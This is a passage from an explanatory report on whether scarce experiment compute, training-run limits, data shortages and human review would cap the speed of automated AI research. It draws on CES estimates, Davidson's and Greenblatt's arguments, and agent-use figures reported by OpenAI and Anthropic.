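E is experiment compute and L is research labour after the parallelisation penalty, each as a multiple of what the laboratory has today, so E, L and output all start at 1. The weight α sets how much experiments matter at the start, as the exponent a did in E^a × L^b.

The elasticity of substitution σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses about σ percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one, E^α × L^(1 − α).

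### The ceiling on research speed

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a ceiling. Suppose that ρ is −0.2, the weights are equal, and experiment compute stays at 1:

1. With 100 times the labour, L^ρ is 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and 0.70 to the power −5 is about 6, so research goes six times as fast.
2. With a million times the labour, L^ρ is 0.06, the average is 0.53, and research goes about 24 times as fast.
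3. With unlimited labour, L^ρ is 0 and the average is 0.5. Research goes 32 times as fast, and no number of further researchers can raise that.

The ceiling moves a long way with small changes in ρ:

| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
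| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which get less attention. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company minimises its costs, the weight on each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same split held for research, the weight on compute would be two thirds instead of a half, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be about 8 instead of 32.

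The limit from scarce experiments is separate from the one that human-only tasks impose under partial automation. Tadepalli models only the limit from human-only tasks, but notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

Epoch AI used the formula to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. It had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in US manufacturing. Davidson reconstructs the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4, so even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as fast. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to somewhere between about 2 and 100 times.

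### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. If σ is constant, it can be estimated from how compute per employee changes as the price of compute changes relative to wages. Suppose that an hour of a researcher's pay buys ten times as much compute as before. At σ = 1, the company would use ten times as much compute per researcher, leaving its split of spending unchanged. At σ = 0.5, it would use only about three times as much, because extra compute is of little use without extra people.

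They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

They estimated σ in two ways. One takes research compute itself as the input. The other takes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they define as research compute divided by the compute used for training, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The results, with standard errors in brackets, were very different:

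| Data used | σ with research compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A σ of 2.58 would mean that researchers can easily replace compute, so there would be no ceiling. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, doubling the researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

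The two estimates differ because a unit of compute got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Compute prices fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by buying so much more compute that its share of their spending rose. Buyers do this when one input can easily replace the other. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers could easily replace these experiments, companies would have shifted their spending towards staff. Instead, they spent a larger share on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments.

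Whitfill and Wu say the data are better for the first version, but they also describe a test that counts against it. If research compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, yet the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This is a reason to doubt the first version, but it doesn't establish the second, since both could be wrong.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for it, the 1:3 ratio of research to training reported for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. If the ratio was really 2:3 throughout, the error wouldn't matter much, because multiplying every observation by the same number leaves σ unchanged, but it would matter if the ratio changed over the decade.

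The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is especially damaging for the second estimate. It implies that each company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input that researchers are supposed to replace. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. In effect, the calculation measures how much headcount moved with prices after accounting for training compute, which was hardly at all. The equation explains 98% of the variation, but part of that close fit comes from comparing training compute with itself.

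The first estimate isn't robust either. Calculating compute prices differently reduces it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the two results qualitatively similar, although the lower one makes researchers and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. With equal weights, the lower estimate would bring back a ceiling, at about 325 times today's speed. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages are guesses from job adverts and salary websites. If researchers became more productive, their pay and the amount of compute each of them can use could also both rise, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wage levels to predict the companies' wages, and got similar results.

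Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether larger training runs increase the compute that experiments need, the assumption that separates the two versions. They think the best test would be to give teams inside a laboratory randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

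In Forethought's interviews, the five researchers answered something close to the first of those questions when they estimated the speed-up from 900 times as much labour without extra compute for experiments. With equal weights and no parallelisation penalty, a 1.5-fold speed-up implies a σ of about 0.4, a threefold one 0.6, a tenfold one 0.8, and a 20-fold one 0.9. All of these are below 1, but a parallelisation penalty can change that. If duplication reduced the 900-fold increase to 30-fold, a tenfold speed-up would imply a σ of about 1.8. Seeing that extra researchers add little therefore doesn't show whether they are short of experiments or repeating each other's work.

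### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson thinks that estimates from the wider economy make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. In the formula, doubling labour raises output by 40% if ρ = −0.2 and by 41% if ρ = −0.1. No study of factories could detect that difference, but however much labour is added, output can rise at most 32-fold in the first case and 1,024-fold in the second.

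Studies over longer periods also tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers soon runs short of machines, but companies find better ways to use the extra people over time. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to make this adjustment in days or weeks. In principle, enough of them could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this isn't practical, but it means that ρ can't stay negative as the number of researchers grows without limit.

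The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the distinction matters because automated researchers would get better as well as more numerous.

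Another argument is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed even if the number of chips is, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If software efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One reply, which Whitfill and Wu build into their second version, is that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number doesn't rise with efficiency.

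Davidson answers that laboratories may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. The first answer is optimistic, since some methods only work at scale. Growth in the number of researchers over the same decade weakens the second, because it may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

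He also argues that one route to progress that isn't limited by compute is enough. A laboratory could design better experiments, collect better data, or improve the software that turns a model into an agent. The CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, but a laboratory can abandon a route that needs too many chips and move its researchers to another.

Davidson gives most weight to these two arguments, about experiments and alternative routes, and to one about the ceiling itself. Based on what abundant AI researchers could do, such as stopping failed experiments early and optimising every piece of software, he judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But he derives this range from a guess about the ceiling, so the formula adds no evidence of its own. Three of the four researchers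 who gave Forethought an estimate for three to five years of progress evidently didn't find a low ceiling absurd, since they put the speed-up from 900 times the labour at 3.3 or less.

Davidson says the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. But at 1,000 times, the formula gives a research speed of 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0, about a threefold difference. Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

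Another objection is that CES describes research at a single moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that even if extra researchers barely speed up this month's work, their ideas could make both researchers and chips more productive next month. If efficiency gains double the number of useful experiments as well as the number of researchers, the ceiling doubles too. CES can still be part of a model that tracks these gains over time, but it can't be used alone to predict how fast research will be a year later.

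### A world with one slow researcher

Davidson's calculations give labour and compute equal weights, which assumes that they are about equally valuable today. Critics challenge this assumption by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than other people. If he applied the formula with ρ = −0.4 to his own situation, he would conclude that an unlimited supply of geniuses could make research only about six times as fast. His estimate would be too low, because real laboratories are far more than six times as fast as he would be.

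The critics also point out that between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, they argue, researchers would by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless. Companies would then be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute, but they spend heavily on it.

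Davidson replies that the slow researcher would have no reason to assume equal weights. That researcher couldn't use the chips he already had, so another chip would be worth nothing to him. Today's laboratories pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must be worth a lot.

Davidson finds the historical argument more convincing. It moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2 if the input is raw compute, but he thinks it has much less force if the input is near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run, the number a laboratory can run is 100 times its total compute divided by the compute of that run. Davidson guesses that this number has stayed level or fallen a little over the past decade, because training runs grew so fast. He thinks effective labour grew about tenfold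 over the same period, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality.

A ρ of −0.4 gives plausible results when labour grows tenfold and the number of experiments stays the same. If 1% more labour raised output by 0.5% before the increase, it would raise output by about 0.28% afterwards. Experiments would have become the scarcer input, but laboratories would still want more researchers. They would also have to spend ever more on compute to keep the number of experiments constant, which fits their spending so far.

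So the slow researcher is a good argument against applying a low σ to raw compute, but not a decisive one against applying it to near-frontier experiments. Applying it to those experiments still has the awkward implication that a company with very slow staff would get almost nothing from extra chips. Davidson doubts this, since such a company could use the chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs.

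### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea of a slow workforce into a comparison of three companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. SlowCorp has fewer staff, less time, and nobody better than the median researcher at today's leading companies. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years of working time and their chips seem 50 times slower to them.

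| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of today's leading companies | Today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

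Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that making a company's staff faster, more numerous and better should help it about as much as making them slower, fewer and worse would hurt it. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects only a small gain from automation has to explain either why SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, or why today's workforce happens to be at the point where further improvement stops helping.

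The workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. This difference is deliberate, because Greenblatt expects a larger parallelisation penalty in a larger workforce. With his exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, the two increases multiply effective labour by about 3.1 and 3.2. Together with the 50-fold change in working time, each step multiplies effective labour by about 160, before counting quality.

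This makes it possible to test the comparison with the CES formula. Total computing is the same at all three companies, so only labour changes. With equal weights at NormalCorp and quality left out, the results are:

| σ | NormalCorp's speed relative to SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's speed relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 38 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 23 times | 7 times |
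| 1 | 13 times | 13 times |
| 2.58 | 3 times | 55 times |

The two steps are alike only at σ = 1. In every row, the two speed-ups multiply to about 160, so for a given change in labour, a larger loss at SlowCorp means a smaller gain at AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt infers the opposite. His reasoning still works if a reader's main doubt is how much speed and quality are worth, since valuing them more would make both steps larger. But it can't show that σ is close to 1, because treating the steps as symmetric already assumes that.

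Greenblatt illustrates this objection with a wheat farm, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but having a hundred times as much barely improves it. He doubts that the objection applies to AI research, since the field has kept progressing while its compute changed by more than seven orders of magnitude. This repeats the historical argument against complements and has the same weakness if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

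The steps also differ in staff quality, since SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp makes everyone as good as the best. If a few exceptional people choose a company's direction, the harm from losing them is greater than the benefit of having thousands of them. People also need time to get started on a project, so a week may yield less than a fiftieth of a year's progress. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to allow for this.

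Readers raised a more practical difference. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. Today's research methods suit companies with roughly NormalCorp's ratio, and a normal training run wouldn't finish in SlowCorp's week. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have automated its experiments and found ways to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, so the comparison gives little guidance about AutomatedCorp.

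The discussion also suggests a way around the shortage of near-frontier experiments. AutomatedCorp could plan a smaller final training run, so that smaller experiments would count as near the frontier. A run of 10^25 operations might use a thousandth of the compute available to the company, which would be like giving up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The company could make up for that if research at the smaller scale went many times faster. But the methods it found might not work at larger scales, and it couldn't study abilities that only larger models have.

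### What extra chips and researchers are worth

After full automation, a laboratory would probably have far more research labour relative to its experiments than it has today. Suppose it has 100 times as much labour and the same experiment compute, again with equal weights at the start. The gain from doubling one input and leaving the other alone then depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain from twice the experiment compute | Gain from twice the research labour |
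|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 0.71 | 80% | 9% |
| 0.83 | 63% | 21% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 5% | 94% |

Doubling the number of copies would raise output by less than the last column suggests, because the parallelisation penalty applies first. At σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the increase would be 19%.

Extra chips are valuable throughout the table because they can run either researchers or experiments. A developer should use most of them for researchers at a σ of 2.58 and most of them for experiments at a σ below 1. σ also determines how the split changes when each copy needs less compute. If each copy needs a fifth as much, the best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips falls by a factor of 5^(1 − σ), which is 1.3 at σ = 0.83 and 2.2 at σ = 0.5. In Dean's forecast, the ratio falls by a factor of 2.5 while the model shrinks to a fifth of its size. That would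 imply a σ of about 0.4 if nothing else changed, but the speed and quality of the researchers change too.

A developer short of chips can make up for it with copies of AI researchers that need less compute to run only if σ is high. When σ is low, it gains much more from software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, provided that the smaller experiments still give reliable results.

The value of better researchers depends on what makes them better. A copy that only writes code faster adds to labour, so it adds little when σ is low. Research taste may instead multiply the value of every experiment, as the AI Futures Model assumes. Doubling taste would then be worth at least as much as doubling experiment compute, and better taste would remain valuable even at a σ near zero, where a million extra copies with the same taste would add nothing.

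## Delays and shortages that more chips do not remove

The formulas for combining labour and compute include how many experiments a laboratory can run but not how long each one takes. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a laboratory can have plenty of chips and still be short of time. If each experiment runs for six days, a laboratory can finish at most 30 successive rounds in 180 days. With ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many experiments in each round, but it still gets only 30 chances to learn from the results.

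A delay that adds the same number of days for two developers reduces the advantage of having more chips. Suppose a leader's researchers need one day of work per experiment and a follower's need two. The leader is twice as fast if neither has to wait for results, but only 1.14 times as fast if both then wait six days. A delay that makes every step take 50% longer for both developers does not change their relative speed.

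### Waiting for experiments

*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of draft notes for a simulation of AI research, divides an experiment into designing it, designing the software, programming, running it and analysing the results. In the simulation, better AI speeds up every part except the run. Suppose design takes one day, the software work two, the run six and the analysis one. If AI did everything but the run instantly, the cycle would shrink from ten days to six, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

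This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here p is 0.4, so researchers who think twice as fast make the cycle 1.25 times as fast, and researchers who think a hundred times as fast make it 1.66 times as fast.

More chips can shorten some runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guess that giving one team all of a company's experiment compute instead of a fifth would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would have little to do while the team wrote code. If five times the chips make a run five times as short, Amdahl's law implies that running takes about 42% of the team's time. Once AI writes the code almost instantly, they expect the same change to make the team about five times as fast. The ten-day example shows a similar pattern:

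| Change | Thinking and coding (days) | Running (days) | Speed of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Instant thinking and coding | 0 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Five times the chips per run | 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Both, if no run can take less than 3 days | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |

AI can also save running time by watching experiments and stopping those that have clearly worked or failed. If it stopped half of the six-day runs at the halfway point, the average run would take 4.5 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that all such savings, including those from catching bugs before a run starts, would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. They guess that if AI made coding about 100 times as fast, software research would become only five times as fast overall.

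In the simulation, each team can have up to three experiments under way at once, so it can keep working while it waits for a result. This produces more results per month, but each result still takes as long to arrive, so this helps least when each experiment depends on the one before.

Waiting for runs to finish reduces the advantage of the lab with more chips only when that lab can't use its extra chips to shorten the runs. Small experiments probably reach that point early, because a run that already takes an hour has little time left to save. For large experiments, how much extra chips can shorten a run depends on how training works.

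### How far chips can shorten a training run

Training the most advanced models takes several months, according to *Seesaw (2025)*. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters and apply the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so the steps have to happen one after another. Within a step, each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, identify these two dependencies as the main obstacles to ever larger runs once hardware improvements are exhausted.

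A developer can use extra chips to process larger batches, which reduces the number of training steps. Well below the *critical batch size*, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Above it, further increases save fewer and fewer steps. In the formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, a run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum possible number of steps. Doubling the chips and the batch from there shortens the run by 25% and uses 50% more computation. Increasing both tenfold shortens it by 45% and uses 5.5 times the computation, and no number of chips can shorten it by more than half.

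These percentages are only a guide, because *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original theory no longer holds for the way developers now adjust the size of each step during training. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the limit rises with the amount of training text but hardly changes with model size, so runs on more text can use more chips. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the limit during training and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better results.

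The other option is to split the same batch among more chips so that each step takes less time. Usually, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process part of the batch and combine their adjustments. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that each group must receive nearly two numbers per parameter in every step, however many groups share the work. Adding groups reduces the arithmetic each one does but not the data it receives, so eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

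For a three-month run on H100-era hardware, they estimate that this starts to waste a lot of computing power above about 10^28 operations, a size they expected training runs to reach around the end of 2027. Above about 10^31 operations, delays in sending messages would make the run impossible. A one-month run would reach both limits at smaller sizes, because the steps would have to fit into less time. These figures come from a theoretical model, since a real test would take millions of chips.

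Reinforcement learning adds another wait, because the model has to finish an attempt before the developer can train on the outcome. An attempt of a million tokens at 100 tokens per second takes nearly three hours. A thousand successive rounds would take about 116 days, however many attempts the developer ran in parallel. Developers can overlap some rounds by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model. More hardware can still shorten other parts of the process. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that adding hardware works best when larger batches don't lengthen each step and stay near or below the critical batch size.

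Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much these training runs would slow an automated laboratory's accelerating research. In its central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

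The delay is much longer if automation arrives before the laboratory has shortened its training runs. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, capabilities grow without limit after 5 months if new ideas take effect at once. Retraining extends this to 10 months if the first run took 30 days and to 16 months if it took 100 days. All these estimates assume that developers can spread training over enough chips, which the batch and communication limits could restrict. But some improvements, such as better software for agents or ways to run the same model with less compute, don't require a new training run.

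A minimum training time narrows the leader's advantage in speed more than its advantage in scale. Suppose a run takes a follower 100 days and the leader has twice as many chips. With no minimum, the leader would finish in 50 days. If the minimum is 80 days, the leader is only 1.25 times as fast. But it can use its spare chips for other runs, or train a model with twice the compute in the same 100 days, as long as the larger run stays within the communication limits.

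### Data that chips cannot simply produce

Chips also save less time when a developer runs out of fresh text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the same text many times. The models did best with batches of about 64 sequences, compared with 512 to 2,048 in public recipes for models of similar size. The random variation between small batches probably keeps a model from memorising the text, but they also require many more training steps. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result.

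Developers would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model rather than wait that long. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the sizes Min tested. Still, Min tried several ways to get the benefits of small batches while spreading the work over more chips, and none gave a clear and consistent improvement.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that a lack of data may delay full automation. The internet has plenty of code but few records of researchers showing good taste, and developers may have to record their staff's screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. But Forethought expects data to matter less once AI can do the research. Better algorithms need less data, as well as less compute, to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

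It expects two slowdowns after that point:

- Developers now improve their data by collecting the work of human experts. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.
- AI knows current methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When it invents a new method, no such material exists, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI could match human researchers on the old methods and fall behind them on its own inventions.

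Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress can still accelerate. In its example, one step takes six months instead of four, and another takes one and a half months instead of one. Forethought thinks it unlikely that data would make the whole process take more than twice as long.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, expects a delay of several years. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempts to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI laboratories,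 says in the same article that there are too few human experts to design them.

Some of this evidence has little to do with research speed. Making chips is physical work, and so is driving, which critics cite because self-driving cars took decades. AI research is one of the easier jobs to collect data on, because an automated laboratory can monitor its own researchers and test its own fixes. McIntyre's complaint is more relevant, but it concerns a stage when human experts still design the tasks.

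One reader of Forethought's article objected more persuasively that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI that learns slowly from new examples might never sustain an acceleration. Forethought's argument that every step slows by the same proportion relies on AI remaining good enough at research to fix this weakness. If AI's own inventions left it worse at research than humans, progress would depend on people again until someone found a better way for AI to learn.

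Slowdowns like those Forethought describes would leave two developers' relative speeds about the same if both met them at the same stage. Other data problems affect developers unequally. Chips can generate practice material for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the leader can turn its extra chips into extra data in those fields. Its revenue also pays for experts, and Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which more capable AI brings in more income and more data. A follower can save compute by training on the outputs of the leader's models, as Anthropic alleges three Chinese developers did. More chips do not shorten the wait for either developer when someone first has to demonstrate and record a skill.

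### Work that people keep or have to check

As under partial automation, any work left to people limits how fast research can go. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, a commenter gives an example: if AI barely helps with 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast. Full automation by definition leaves no such work, but one of the *AI 2027* forecasters says in the same discussion that data collection should be treated separately.

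A laboratory also won't necessarily hand over all the work AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people could keep research jobs because of regulation or because organisations are slow to change. A laboratory might, for example, require a person to approve large training runs or access to customers' data.

Checking results is likely to be the largest of these tasks. Suppose people must approve every change to the next model, and 100 reviewers each approve two a day. The laboratory can adopt at most 200 changes a day, whether its researcher copies propose 300 or 300,000. More copies still help a little by giving reviewers better proposals to choose from, but only if something can pick out the best ones with little effort.

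Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. This could produce a short burst of progress. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one, it can reduce total compute use by at most half.

When human review limits the pace of research, extra chips give the developer that has them little advantage. Two developers with the same number of reviewers and the same rules can adopt changes at the same rate, even if one runs ten times as many copies of its AI researcher. A developer with more reviewers or looser rules can go faster with fewer chips, and one that must pause for safety may gain nothing from its chips during the pause. If developers trust AI to do the reviewing, however, the one with more chips can check more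 results, because the reviewers also run on chips.

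## What laboratories have measured so far

No laboratory has published a measurement of how much faster its research goes when it runs more AI researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much work AI agents do for their staff, which is easier to count. Each company compiled its own figures, and neither knows what its staff would have achieved with fewer agents.

### Agent use at OpenAI and Anthropic

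OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time, as if each person kept one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

An hour of running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. In these figures, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

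The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents therefore cost about half as much as a junior researcher, and agents at the 90th percentile cost about six times as much. Fortune (2026) describes most users as sparing and hesitant with agents. These users are probably limited by how much work they can hand over and check rather than by the supply of chips.

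OpenAI also found that active experimenters ran more experiments on average in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its compute had also grown a lot, so agents may explain only part of the increase. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, and high-level planning was a tiny part of their output. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these counts, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

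Anthropic rates its research work on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the ratings come from internal records such as Slack messages.

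The share of work that Claude does differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work without supervision and the staff moved to the remaining work, Davidson's formula for partial automation would give a speed-up of at least 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. Supervising Claude reduces the speed-up, while Claude's help with the remaining work increases it.

The count of 30,000 agents running at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform is hard to convert into a number of researchers. Anthropic analysed just over a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions the 30,000 agents made that month, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average, so an agent counted as running may spend much of its time writing or waiting for a program to finish.

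### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic judges the effect on progress to be much smaller than its figures on agent use might suggest. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on a new model's abilities and risks) that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its progress. It attributed the acceleration mostly to engineering, not research judgement. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that this model also did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

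Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises the value of one researcher's work. He presents the estimate as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with code. If a researcher's output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.83.

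That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and a researcher's other work. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity between researchers and experiments.) Other values give nearly the same answer:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
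| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding as they get faster at it. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that coding had become 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code easily replaces other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

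The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that too lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code that hardly helps their research, because writing code has become easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

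This is below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Such reports deserve some suspicion, since the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models.

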